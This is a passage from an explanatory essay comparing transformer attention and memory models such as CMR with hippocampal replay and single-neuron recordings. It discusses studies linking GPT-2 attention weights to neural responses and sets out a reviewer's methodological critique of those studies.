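Salvatore and Zhang argue that the convergence between translation models and CMR shows why human memory relies on context. Engineers tried many designs for translation and kept one that resembles CMR, so the design probably serves a purpose. Later engineers, though, kept attention but dropped the recurrent hidden state, the counterpart of CMR's drifting context. By the same reasoning, the history of translation supports looking back at earlier states but offers little support for the slow drift that CMR uses to explain human recall.

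### Replay as recall

Hippocampal replay may follow the same rules as recall. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2024), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, note that replay over-represents important events, runs backwards when an animal consumes a reward, and sometimes avoids paths the animal took recently. An influential explanation is that replay teaches the animal how valuable different places are. Zhou and colleagues instead propose that a drifting context reactivates memories, as it does in CMR.

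In November 2026, George Cai, Samuel Gershman and colleagues reported support for a similar idea in rats. According to the Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026), they found that recall-like dynamics explain hippocampal replay better than models in which activity follows a smooth, sequential path. Recall in a model like CMR usually moves to a nearby item but can also skip or jump, whereas a bump of activity sliding across a continuous attractor passes through every place on the way. If the result holds, a sliding bump cannot fully explain replay.

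The finding supports context-based recall more than it supports attention. CMR uses a softmax to choose among memories, but other rules for choosing would also produce jumps. The researchers behind this evidence also overlap. Gershman led the work on the key-value hypothesis, and Marcelo Mattar worked on both the rat study and the comparison of induction heads with CMR.

A looser parallel comes from a small transformer that Fang and Rajan trained on simulated mazes, where it had to choose good moves using a record of earlier exploration. In new grid-shaped mazes, it performed almost as well as possible after finding the reward once, and it took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. They consider its retrieval of memories when choosing a move consistent with hippocampal replay. Its memory tokens also stored partial calculations that it used to choose moves.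 As with the grid-like units in other trained networks, the resemblance does not show which mechanism the brain uses.

### Hippocampal neurons and GPT-2

The closest comparison between neurons and a transformer's attention weights comes from recordings in people. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, recorded single neurons in the hippocampus while participants listened to podcasts. They found that the neurons' response to a word corresponded to a weighted sum of the non-contextual embeddings of that word and the words that give it context. A non-contextual embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning and stays the same wherever the word occurs.

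Attention also produces weighted sums, so the team compared the neural weights with GPT-2's. Words that received more weight in the neural responses tended to receive more attention in the model. The neurons also encoded a word's position within its clause, both as a place in the order and with something like the sine and cosine waves that the original transformer uses for position. Their activity was related to several possible next words at once.

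Words that occur close together tend to have related meanings, and this could produce much of the result without any attention. Nastase (2026) raised this problem in *Open reviews*, in an otherwise positive review of the study. If neural activity at one word predicts activity at the next, the response to a word will partly reflect the words before it, even in a cell that responds only to what it hears and whose response fades slowly. As Nastase says, the match with GPT-2 is more interesting than the weighted sum alone, but it may have the same weakness. Suppose a cell's response to each word halves with every new word, so that the last four words, starting with the most recent, contribute in the proportions 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If a language model gave the same words weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two sets of numbers would correlate at 0.96, even though the cell does not select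 among the words.

Nastase also questioned the statistical tests. The team estimated chance levels by shuffling the words, which destroys the similarity between neighbours in the comparison data but leaves it in the real data, so slow changes could make an effect look significant. Nastase recommended shuffling whole blocks or shifting the data in time, which would preserve most of that similarity. He also asked the team to test predictions on data the fitted model had never seen, preferably a whole story. If the test words come from the same passages as the training words, the model can do well because neighbouring words are alike. Some of the effects were also small.

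Other brain data show that simple timing signals can be mistaken for a similarity in architecture. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* examined an untrained version of GPT-2. Some researchers had concluded from this model's apparent ability to predict brain activity that the transformer's architecture is itself brain-like. On test data from unbroken stretches of text, word position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity that the untrained model explained, in each of three datasets. The analysis does not cover the hippocampal recordings or GPT-2's trained attention weights, but Katlowitz's neurons encode word position, so the same mistake is possible with those recordings.

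Nastase reviewed the preprint, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in November 2026, so some criticisms may not apply to the final version. A strong control would compare words at the same distance from the current word. In "the dog that chased the cat was tired", GPT-2 might give "dog" more weight at "tired" than a slow decay would predict. If hippocampal responses also favoured distant, relevant words over nearer, less relevant ones, a fading trace could not explain the match.

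Even then, the hippocampus might receive the combined meaning from the cortex instead of computing it. People with hippocampal damage keep most of their language, although some have trouble working out whom an ambiguous word refers to or reconstructing a story. If the hippocampus did most of the interpreting of words in context, damage to it should disrupt ordinary conversation much more than it does.
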